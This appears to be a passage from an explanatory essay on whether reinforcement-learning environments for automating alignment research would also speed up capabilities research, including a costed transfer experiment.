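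Another proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new papers, then score it on how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from the new papers alone. This would provide a convenient reward for work that normally has none, and it would give human reviewers less to read. But it rewards faithfulness to the original research, so if the original papers share a false assumption, a perfect summary will repeat it.

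These environments would need constant upkeep. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers have to choose benchmarks again for each model, because the old ones are too easy for more capable models.

Some safety researchers think building reinforcement learning environments for alignment research is a mistake because it would also speed up capabilities research. Today's models are bad at messy reasoning and unreliable when there is no clear right answer, and fixing either weakness would help both kinds of research. A method that made models better at philosophy might work just as well for inventing new architectures. The safety label is also easy to abuse, since a company could sell an environment for navigating Wikipedia as safety work by arguing that it reduces hallucinations.

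Defenders of the idea reply that AI companies already spend so much on automating AI research that outsiders can add little. A collection of good philosophical arguments would help models with questions the companies mostly ignore, but probably wouldn't help much with designing a better optimiser.

The two sides disagree about how easily skills transfer between capabilities research and alignment research. If skills transfer easily, alignment environments will speed up capabilities, but they are also less necessary, because capabilities environments will teach alignment research anyway. If skills transfer poorly, alignment environments are more necessary and less risky. The difficult case is uneven transfer. Yin and colleagues found that training on chat, the fuzzier task, helped with mathematics much more than the reverse. If alignment research is similarly the fuzzier of the two kinds of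 research, and transfer follows the same pattern, alignment environments would be necessary and would also speed up capabilities.

No known study has trained one model by RL on both capabilities and alignment research tasks and measured the transfer between them. Gao and colleagues came closest. They included some safety datasets among their environments, but they trained by imitation and didn't compare the safety datasets with the rest.

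The experiment looks affordable. Researchers could train one copy of a model on tasks like Si and colleagues' nanoGPT environment, another on tasks like Chen and colleagues' ten failures, and a third on half of each. If each copy made 68 batches of 128 proposals, testing them would take about 50,000 GPU-hours, or $125,000 at $2.50 an hour. Running the models and the benchmarks would cost extra. All three copies would then attempt new tasks of both kinds. They would also need to attempt alignment research that has no score, such as designing a test for a new kind of deception. Experts would have to grade that research without knowing which copy had produced it.
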